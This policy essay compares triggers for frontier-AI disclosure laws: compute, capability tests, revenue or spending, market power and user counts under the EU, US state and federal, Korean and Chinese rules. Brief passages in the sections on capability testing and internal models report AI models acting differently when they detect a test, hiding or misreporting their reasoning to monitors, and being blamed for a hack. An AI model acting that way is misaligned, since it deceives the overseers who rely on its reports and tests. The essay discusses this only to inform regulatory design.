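Bommasani and colleagues give lawmakers three practical questions to ask about any trigger: when can a developer know which side of the threshold it is on, do people agree on how to measure the quantity, and can outsiders check the result? The table applies these questions to compute and to tests of dangerous abilities.

| | Training compute | Tests of dangerous abilities |
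|---|---|---|
| When a developer can know | Before training, as an estimate | After training |
| Whether people agree how to measure it | Mostly, with disputes over synthetic data and distillation | Not yet |
| Whether outsiders can check it | Yes, if they can monitor the data centres | Yes, if they can repeat the tests on the model |

Compute does best on timing because a developer estimates it for its own budget before training starts, and then has months to prepare its disclosures. EU law makes use of this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or of expecting to reach it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports.

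Checking is weaker in practice than in principle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction it examined can independently verify them by technical means. Relying on developers' own reports is a problem even when they don't deliberately under-count. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and very few complied.

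They conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. If lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for identifying developers that deserve a closer look.

Compute suits the role of a filter, which has to catch nearly all of the dangerous models without bothering too many other developers, but does not have to rank models correctly. A developer caught by mistake might only have to fill in a short form. Training the example model would take about 6.7 million chip-hours, or some $13 million if chips rent for $2 an hour, so the form would add little to the developer's costs. Ansari criticizes relying on compute but still regards a threshold as necessary for screening. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer than capability thresholds and more predictable for companies.

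A filter should therefore sit well below the level where serious danger is likely. The EU's threshold of 10^25 fits this role better than the American threshold of 10^26. If McCandlish's figures are comparable, a filter at 10^26 would miss many of the models it is most meant to catch. A threshold of 10^25 will catch more harmless models every year as training runs grow. This imposes little burden if the first duty is light, but a heavy one if crossing the threshold immediately triggers audits and a full safety framework.

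### A threshold based on dangerous abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds. Each has published a safety framework under which certain abilities trigger stronger security and limits on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A law could use similar thresholds to trigger disclosure.

Suppose a rule put a model in the upper tier if it could complete at least 10 of 40 specified tasks that involve breaking into computer networks. The rule would also have to say what tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power testers may spend on each task. A model that succeeds one time in ten could miss the threshold with one attempt per task and easily reach it with 20. The rule should also require testing a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because otherwise the test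 would partly measure the developer's safeguards, which deserve a separate disclosure.

Bommasani and colleagues compare such a threshold to the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories test for lead. Capability is harder to measure, because a model may do much better with a more skilful tester or better software around it, whereas the amount of lead in a toy doesn't depend on who tests it.

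One test will not cover every danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could have several thresholds, any of which would trigger it, with one for general ability and others for particular risks. A model trained on biological data might do badly on a general test and still be dangerous to release. The state laws would not apply to it if it was too specialised to count as a foundation model.

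Kaplan would add measures of how well a finished model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The second measure would be useful to a regulator but hard for an outsider to test, because it depends on how a company's staff work.

A threshold can also rise as the best models improve. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Mozilla estimates that the best downloadable models lag by four months, which would put them well inside this definition. But the definition only measures how close a model is to the leaders, so a fixed test of dangerous abilities is a better way to judge whether a model is dangerous. Developers of downloadable models need to run that test before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

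### Who would run the tests

A developer can test its model most cheaply because it already has the model and the computers, but it also benefits from a low score. Independent organisations and government institutes have less reason to understate results, but there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety testers probably employed only a few hundred full-time staff in total at the start of 2026. METR, one of the best known, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

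These organisations mostly depend on developers, who choose whether to take part and negotiate the terms. A tester that publishes an unwelcome result may therefore worry about losing access to the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked regularly with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have done so less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before their release.

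A capability trigger that relied on voluntary tests would reward developers for not testing. A company that looked for a dangerous ability and found it would have to disclose more than a company that had an identical model but didn't look. The law therefore has to make testing compulsory for some set of developers before it can use the results to sort them, and training compute is a reasonable way to choose that set. The regulator could then require those developers to run a standard test and, because outside testers are scarce, have outsiders repeat it only for models that score near or above the threshold.

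The law would also need a standard test that it could require. Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that it was too early to write one into law, because experts had not agreed on a set of tests. They proposed that developers first report the tests they were already running, and that regulators gradually make the best ones mandatory. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still considered it an open question which tests were trustworthy enough.

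The AI Act puts a model in the stricter tier if evaluations show "high-impact capabilities", even if it was trained with little compute. The Commission can also designate models for that tier. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's word "presumption" suggests, because officials cannot evaluate every model and will use the threshold to decide which ones to examine. This suggests that a capability trigger needs funding for staff to apply it.

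### Late and understated results

Nobody can finish testing a model's capabilities until the developer finishes training it. By then the developer has chosen the data and may have started using the model internally, so a capability trigger would come too late for duties to disclose how the developer plans or runs the training. Test results also go out of date, because a developer or deployer can later push a model over the threshold by adding tools, training it further or letting it reason for longer.

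Understated results are harder to deal with. Testers may lack the time or skill to bring out everything a model can do. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase further as models improve. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites researchers who say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. If a model can do that, its written reasoning is poor evidence that it tried its best on a test.

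A high score shows that a model has an ability, at least if the test is sound and the answers were not in its training data, but a low score shows only that these testers did not find the ability with the methods they used. A drafter can therefore let a test result move a model into a higher tier automatically, but let it move a model down only if the regulator agrees that the testing was thorough.

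### Models that developers keep to themselves

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies and elsewhere in the field were discussing whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe.

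Mills's sources are anonymous, but figures that Anthropic published the following week also show a gap. Its charts include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. As 机器之心 reports, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

A trigger tied to release would miss all three, although people at the company could be using them every day. Unreleased models can also do harm. Mills reports that such models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Outside testers can currently do little to help because, according to Brundage and colleagues, they usually cannot see what a company uses internally.

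Compute has an advantage as a trigger for internal models because a developer knows roughly how many operations it used whether or not it releases the result. It can therefore report an internal model on the same form as a public one. Tests for dangerous abilities can follow when training ends. Pachocki's proposal includes shared norms for evaluating the next generation of models by the time they are first used, and a disclosure law could use the same deadline. The law would require a confidential report to the regulator before the developer's staff begin to use the model in their work, and a public report on release.

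Existing laws only partly cover models used internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the AI Act still applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but notes that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties would apply. New York requires only upper-tier developers to submit confidential summaries of internal-use risks, so a smaller company could train a model above the compute threshold and use it privately for a year without having to submit one.

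## Choosing economic size or market power as the trigger

A law that attaches duties to a model has to define when a model is new, finished or released. If the law attached the duties to the company instead, they could cover everything the company trains, stores and uses, including models it never releases. The trigger would then be a fact about the company, such as its revenue, research budget or power over customers.

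### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. One reason it gives is that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to capability. But a better measure of capability would not meet all its objections to regulating by model, because some of the danger does not come from any one model.

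A foreign government might steal a training method from a company that guarded it badly, then use it to build a powerful model. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for instance if one was a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and the other was much weaker but had that knowledge. A company might also quietly abolish the internal checks meant to catch such problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time. Developing a drug is slow, and its maker's later actions rarely make a finished pill riskier. Regulators supervise the whole bank, however, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison with banks seems right for a company that changes its models and safeguards every few weeks.

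The approach would also make disclosure duties easier to write. Suppose a developer adjusts the model behind its chatbot every week. A law that requires a report on each new model could produce 52 reports a year or none, depending on how a court reads "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report regularly on any major new abilities it had found, and between those reports if it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

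These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but a law can do that and still use a model to decide which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this hybrid and think it could be a sensible intermediate step. The state laws already work roughly this way. They cover a developer once it has a single frontier model, but an upper-tier developer's safety framework must also address internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models.

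Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on a developer's spending instead of any property of its models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates than one based on compute, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Legislators who are not engineers can also understand a budget more easily than a training method.

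A $1 billion threshold would cover very few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and they take seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread far beyond those firms. They answer that the leaders would still need a special regime because they would pose risks of their own, such as more sophisticated deception by their models. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else, but they mention a second company-based regime, if the number of firms stays manageable, and heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

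Their reply shows that a rule for the largest companies is necessary, but not that it is enough. Mozilla estimates that downloadable models lag the leading ones by four months, so abilities could spread to companies the rule doesn't cover before a regulator had finished studying the leaders' reports. Requiring a short form from every developer would at least let the regulator identify those companies.

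The California Report was more sceptical of company-level thresholds and considered generic ones undesirable in the current AI market. Headcount and revenue are the usual ways to identify a small business, but a small AI company can train a very capable model, and a huge company may train none. The state laws combine company size with training compute, which excludes large companies that train no such models but still misses small companies that do.

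### The money tests in laws and proposals

California's revenue threshold was a political compromise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped an independent audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's list of changes includes no estimate of how risk varies with revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it just by splitting into smaller companies.

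New York began with training cost as its trigger. The version of New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) that the legislature first passed defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. Only the final training run of each model counted. The act priced computing power at the average published rate for renting chips in the United States, so a developer that owned its chips could not report a lower cost.

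The $100 million total made a difference only to companies that trained distilled models. To qualify as a frontier model, a model distilled from another frontier model had to cost at least $5 million to train, while any other model already had to cost more than $100 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk (2026). New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this as narrowing the upper tier. The change does exclude companies with large training budgets and small sales. But if chips become much cheaper, the new test could cover a high-revenue company whose training run cost less than $100 million, which the old test would have left out.

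Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two states.

The federal drafts differ more. The Washington Examiner reports that the Great American AI Act would use the same $500 million threshold for large developers. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the bill also has a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, whom the states cover regardless of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer must have both revenue and AI spending above set amounts over the previous 36 months. A higher tier for "very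 large" developers also requires both.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes combining a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a spending threshold of $100 million a year on training AI models. ARI wants to cover only a handful of well-resourced developers. It would have the regulator review the compute threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by capability.

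Developers disagree about financial thresholds. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had raised the revenue figure to $500 million and counted only revenue derived from AI. It also proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) has no financial threshold for its frontier rules. It would start with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and promptly replace it with a standard based on capability. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on the three state laws and proposes no dollar figure of its own.

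| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, upper tier | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York as first passed | Over 10^26, or distillation | Over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
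| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1 billion in AI research last year, or planned for this year |

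### Three hard cases

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how much the choice of trigger matters. The first is a laboratory that sells nothing, spends $700 million a year on AI research and has just trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The second trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and gives away its weights; it earns $100 million a year from related services and spends $400 million a year on AI. The third is a retailer with $50 billion in annual revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI and trained a model, also with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, to serve its own customers. Each company's revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years.

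If H100 chips run at half their peak speed and cost $2 an hour each, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million. At that rate, the laboratory's training run cost about $225 million and each of the others cost about $135 million.

| Test | Laboratory | Open-weight developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, upper tier | No | No | Yes |
| New York as first passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large | No | Yes | No |
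| ARI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No | No | No |

Judging by compute, the laboratory has the most capable model of the three, yet most of the tests exclude it. It resembles Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. That company had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A revenue test could exempt such a company from the upper tier as long as it kept to that plan. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt it, despite including a spending test, because the Act's definition of a large developer requires revenue as well.

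Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would solve this problem. A developer would then be large if it had enough revenue or enough AI spending, as in Anthropic's proposal. The spending threshold also has to be low enough to cover the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over 36 months averages $333 million a year, which the laboratory easily exceeds, but Anthropic's threshold is $1 billion in a single year.

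DeepSeek is the best-known low-revenue developer of open-weight models, and its figures are lower than the invented company's. Its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the Commission's formula. V3 would therefore have been below every compute threshold in the first table. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Only Ball and Ramakrishnan's test could have covered DeepSeek because of that model, and only if the company's total research budget was far larger than the cost of the run.

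Counting affiliates' revenue can also produce odd results. DeepSeek shares a controlling owner with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. If DeepSeek trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the fund's revenue would count towards California's $500 million revenue threshold, so a good year of trading could move DeepSeek into the upper tier.

The retailer is in the state laws' upper tier because of its grocery sales. That seems strange if revenue is meant to measure a company's importance in AI, but reasonable if it is meant to measure what the company can afford. The retailer could easily pay for a report, and its model could be as dangerous as anyone else's. Counting only AI revenue would exclude the retailer and lead to disputes over accounting. For example, a search company that adds AI summaries to its results would have to decide how much of its advertising income came from AI.

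The compute threshold already keeps most companies with minor AI units outside these laws. IBM has tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but even if it had spent the whole $10 million cost of its Granite model on renting H100s at $2 an hour, training would have used only about 9 × 10^24 operations.

Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often have it audited. Research spending reflects what a developer is building before it has customers, but companies have more freedom to decide what counts as research. The FRONTIER Act limits that freedom by counting AI spending however the company records it for accounting or tax purposes. Training cost is the most closely related to capability, but for the same reason it adds little to a compute threshold. The amount of compute that a fixed cost threshold corresponds to also changes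 with chip prices. If chips rented for $1 an hour instead of $2, a $100 million threshold would start at about 1.8 × 10^26 operations instead of 9 × 10^25.

### The $500 million threshold and current revenues

Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the company takes in $500 million in less than three days. In an average month of that quarter, it took in more than the $5 billion the FRONTIER Act requires over three years for its highest tier.

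The choice between a $100 million and a $500 million threshold therefore makes no difference to the leading developers. The threshold matters only to companies that earn less than $500 million but have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. On the figures above, such a company has spent at least $112 million on one training run, before paying for staff, data and failed experiments. A $1 million report would add less than 1 percent to that cost. The revenue threshold therefore mainly exempts companies with rich investors and few customers, and the cost of reporting makes that exemption hard to justify. The case for an exemption will improve if an ordinary start-up can afford 10^26 operations.

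Cesar Fernandez, who heads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the $500 million revenue threshold. The magazine disagreed, since competitive models now cost billions to develop and a handful of promising start-ups could arguably reach it.

The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, which leaves a gap when a developer grows fast. Suppose a developer earns $400 million in 2026 and then grows as fast as Anthropic did, about twelvefold in a year. It would earn nearly $5 billion in 2027 and stay in the lower tier until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would largely close this gap by checking the 36-month totals on the first day of every month. A state could do the same, or use Ball and Ramakrishnan's method of counting what a company plans to spend in the current year.

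### What a test of market power would measure

None of these tests measures market power. To look for it, competition authorities often begin by asking whether a hypothetical price increase would be profitable. Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers who each pay $100 a year and cost $40 to serve. Its annual profit is $60,000. If it raises its price to $110, it makes $70 per customer, so its profit rises unless it loses more than 142 customers. If fewer than that would leave, the firm has some power over its customers.

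The courts' transcription firm would lose no customers, so it has a great deal of market power despite having very little revenue. A chatbot company with several close rivals might lose a third of its subscribers, whatever its revenue. The calculation doesn't work for people who use a chatbot for free, so an authority would have to ask how many of them would leave if the company made the service worse, perhaps by adding advertisements or collecting more data.

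The answer also depends on how the authority defines the market. A company might have a small share of all AI services, half the market for coding assistants and every customer in one specialised medical field. Lawyers can argue for years about where a market's boundaries lie, so a disclosure rule that required a full market analysis first would be slow and expensive to apply.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 avoids some of this work. It puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. To qualify, a company must meet three criteria, and the Act presumes it meets each one if it reaches certain figures.

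| Criterion | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover for three years or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway between businesses and consumers | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | The same user numbers in each of the last three years |

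A company that reaches the figures can try to persuade the European Commission that it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission can also investigate a company that falls short of them and designate it anyway, considering factors such as how hard it is for customers to switch. The Act applies only to listed kinds of service. The list adopted in 2022 includes search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but has no separate entry for AI models or chatbots.

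The figures measure size, reach and persistence. A chatbot with close rivals could meet all of them if it had enough users for three years, while the transcription firm would meet none. A drafter worried about captive customers should therefore use the figures to find likely cases, and keep the power to designate a small supplier that people cannot avoid. The three-year wait is sensible for deciding whether a company's position is durable, but it would be far too long for a rule about dangerous models.

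### Whether dominance justifies safety disclosure

A developer's market share does not change how well its model can design a weapon. The harm argument therefore gives no reason to demand a safety framework from a dominant company with a weak model, or to exempt a minor competitor with a strong one. Competition can even make safety worse, because a developer that fears losing customers may shorten its tests to release a model sooner, and safety disclosure rules limited to dominant companies would not cover that developer.

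Dominance justifies commercial disclosure because customers who cannot leave need to know how the supplier sets prices, what it does with their data, whether it favours its own products and when it plans to change or withdraw a model they rely on. The Digital Markets Act has duties of this kind. Gatekeepers must tell advertisers, on request, the price and fees they paid for each advertisement, and must give the Commission an independently audited description of how they profile consumers.

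A fault in one widely used AI model could disable many organisations at once. The California committee's analysis of SB 53 warns that when hospitals and banks rely on a few models, a flaw in one can spread through a whole sector. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a very widely used AI system to a large bank for similar reasons, and point out that an attack on it could do dramatic harm even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own.

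The number of organisations that use a model determines how far a failure spreads, but the supplier's market power affects how long the disruption lasts. A hospital that can switch suppliers the same day is inconvenienced for a morning, but one with no alternative may have to cancel operations for a week. A dominant supplier should therefore also have to disclose its record of failures, its plans for restoring service and what customers would need to switch, even if its model is years behind the frontier.

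## Choosing reach as the trigger

A flaw in a widely used AI system can affect everyone who relies on it, so a disclosure rule aimed at such flaws needs a count of those people. Regulators have more practice counting users than measuring capability. The EU has collected user counts from social networks, marketplaces and search engines since 2023, and in August 2026 it put ChatGPT in its top tier because of the number of people using it.

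### Five ways to count

Registered users are the easiest to count, because a company keeps a list of accounts. But the list includes people who signed up once and never came back, and it leaves out anyone who uses the service without an account. Monthly active users, the people who use a service at least once in a month, are closer to its real audience, but to count them the company has to work out whether a visitor on a phone and a visitor on a laptop are the same person.

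The number of business customers measures how many organisations depend on a system, though it counts a bank and a corner shop equally. The number of queries measures how heavily people use the system, but an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one task. All four counts can leave out people who are affected by the system but never use it, such as job applicants screened with it. The table adds a fifth count for these people and compares three hypothetical systems.

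| | Homework app | Contract-checking tool | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users | 5 million | 150,000 | 60 |
| Monthly active users | 1.2 million | 80,000 | 60 |
| Business customers | 0 | 12,000 | 1 |
| Queries a month | 30 million | 8 million | 20,000 |
| People it makes decisions about in a year | 0 | 0 | 240,000 |

The benefits system has only 60 users, all of them caseworkers, so it would fall below most user thresholds. Yet one of its mistakes could leave a family unable to pay the rent.

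A count of users also leaves out how much each person relies on a system. Suppose 50,000 people talk to a companion chatbot for two hours a day, while a million people use a recipe assistant for two minutes a month. The chatbot has a twentieth as many users but 90 times the hours of use, so a lower user threshold for companion services would be reasonable.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

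The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts its heaviest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That is about 10 percent of the EU's population, according to the text from the Council of the European Union. A platform in this sense stores what its users post and shows it to the public. Legislators reasoned that services of this size strongly influence public debate, trade and the spread of information, and that their failures could do disproportionate harm.

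Every platform and search engine has to publish its count at least twice a year, as an average over the previous six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains whom to include. On a platform, anyone who sees the content counts, even without an account or a purchase, and so do the traders and advertisers who post there. On a search engine, only people who enter a query and see the results count. A company should avoid double-counting people who use both its app and its website if it can, but the Act does not permit it to track people for this purpose. It may leave out bots it can identify.

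When a service grows quickly, its average user count lags behind its current one. If a service has 20 million users in January and gains 8 million every month, it has 60 million in June, but its six-month average is only 40 million. Regulators can ask for an updated count at any time, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, because the new figure is also a six-month average.

The guidance also has a confusing sentence, under which the count should reflect everyone who used the service at least once in the previous six months. If 60 million people each visit once in that time, spread evenly, the monthly average is 10 million, but a company that followed the sentence literally would report 60 million. The Act's wording supports the lower figure, and the guidance isn't binding. Anyone drafting a similar rule should state the period once and include a worked example.

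Small differences in counting users can decide whether a platform enters the top tier. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* gives a count of 46.6 million for Roblox, a gaming platform that entered the tier in August 2026. A count 4 percent lower would have kept Roblox out.

A service enters the top tier only when the Commission designates it. The Commission can use the company's figure or any other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by failing to publish a count. If the Commission relies on other information, the company has 10 working days to respond. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision.

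A designated service must assess the risks it creates at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and the protection of children. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for a yearly independent audit, publish a searchable record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply regardless of revenue. Wikipedia, which is run by a charity, has been in the top tier since 2023, so a drafter who copies the audit duty may want to help non-profit services pay for it.

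### The Zalando and Amazon cases

Two online shops have challenged their designations in court. One, the German fashion retailer Zalando, sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part of its site is an online platform under the Act. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the value of the outside sellers' sales.

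The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the judges accepted the higher figure because Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not. For some products, Zalando used the same page whoever the seller was, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as having seen the information.

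Under the judgment, a company that cannot separate two groups of users has to count them all, which is a useful default for drafters. This may overstate the reach of the regulated part, but only the company can improve its records, and it would otherwise have a reason not to keep any. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the law was applied unevenly because there was no common counting method. That complaint has some force, since the Act lets the Commission write a binding method and the 2023 guidance was only advice.

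In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users but challenged the threshold itself before the General Court of the European Union. It argued that marketplaces do not cause the systemic risks the duties are meant to reduce, and that legislators could have chosen less restrictive measures. The judges agreed that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they can be expensive and can force a company to reorganise, but held that the interference was justified. They dismissed the case in November 2025.

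An AI company could argue, as Amazon did, that its product is the wrong kind of service for a user threshold. Legislators can prepare for this argument by recording which harms grow with the number of users. In Zalando's case, the court pointed out that a marketplace with 45 million users can help sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population. For chatbots, the harms might include false medical advice or biased answers about an election.

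### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

OpenAI publishes a count of monthly EU users of ChatGPT's web search function. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 11.2 million as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The count was 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, which is more than four times the threshold and about 41 percent of the EU's population.

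The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first generative AI service in the top tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, about 15 months after the end of the first reporting period in which ChatGPT's average number of users exceeded 45 million.

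The published count includes only people who use search, while many others chat with the model without searching the web. Commentators disagree about how far the duties extend beyond search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision does not appear to separate the two, and see a case for treating chat as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

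The broader reading seems more persuasive. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says that designation brings powers to investigate related systems where applicable. Someone who asks a health question may not notice whether the answer came from a web search or the model's training. But there is precedent for a narrower view. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service.

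The designation will let outsiders study effects that user counts do not measure. For example, researchers can request data on how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to publish a record of the advertisements it has begun to show in Europe.

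A rule written for AI should count everyone who uses the system, to avoid the dispute over search. Under the Digital Services Act, a chatbot with 100 million users that never searched the web might not qualify as a search engine, in which case its number of users would make no difference.

### User thresholds in AI laws

Several AI laws already contain reach tests, with much lower thresholds and different consequences. The European Commission considers reach when deciding whether a general-purpose model belongs in the EU AI Act's stricter tier for systemic risk. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes that it has a high impact on the EU market. This doesn't automatically put the model in the stricter tier because, as Bommasani and colleagues explain, the Commission may also consider the number of registered end users, the model's size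 and its test results.

California's SB 942, a 2024 law on AI-generated content, covers companies that produce a generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, video or audio clip, and must put hidden marks in its output. The system has to be publicly accessible in California, but the definition does not require the million users to live there. It also specifies no averaging period, so it is unclear whether the law covers a service with 1.05 million users one month and 950,000 the next.

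South Korea's AI Basic Act uses reach to decide which foreign AI companies need a representative in the country, so that officials can contact the largest ones. Under its enforcement decree, a company needs a representative if it averages at least a million daily users there or its revenue passes a set threshold. The duty to tell people that a product uses generative AI applies to companies of any size.

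China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a service to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which is a matter of judgement rather than a number. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published draft rules that would add user thresholds for companion-type services. A provider would need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, the latter being about one in 14,000 people in China.

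| Law or draft | Reach test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments, audits and data for researchers |
| EU AI Act | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumption of high market impact, one factor in designation |
| California SB 942 | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Detection tool and marks on generated content |
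| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 1 million daily users in the country, or enough revenue | A representative in the country for foreign companies |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Ability to influence or mobilise the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing |
| China's 2025 draft on companion services | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | Security assessment |

China's public-opinion test can cover a small service that has influential users but would fall below a numerical threshold. It also lets officials decide whose speech deserves scrutiny, and companies cannot easily predict what they will decide. A democratic government that wanted similar flexibility would need to publish narrower criteria and let companies challenge decisions in court.

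### Systems that user counts miss

The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens after people download it. Download counts don't help much, because a hosting company might serve ten million people from a single download, while an automated program might download the same file a thousand times for one engineer. The AI Act's count of registered business users doesn't help much either, because people may be able to use the model without registering. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open models may lack this information and suggest that other ways of monitoring the market may be necessary.

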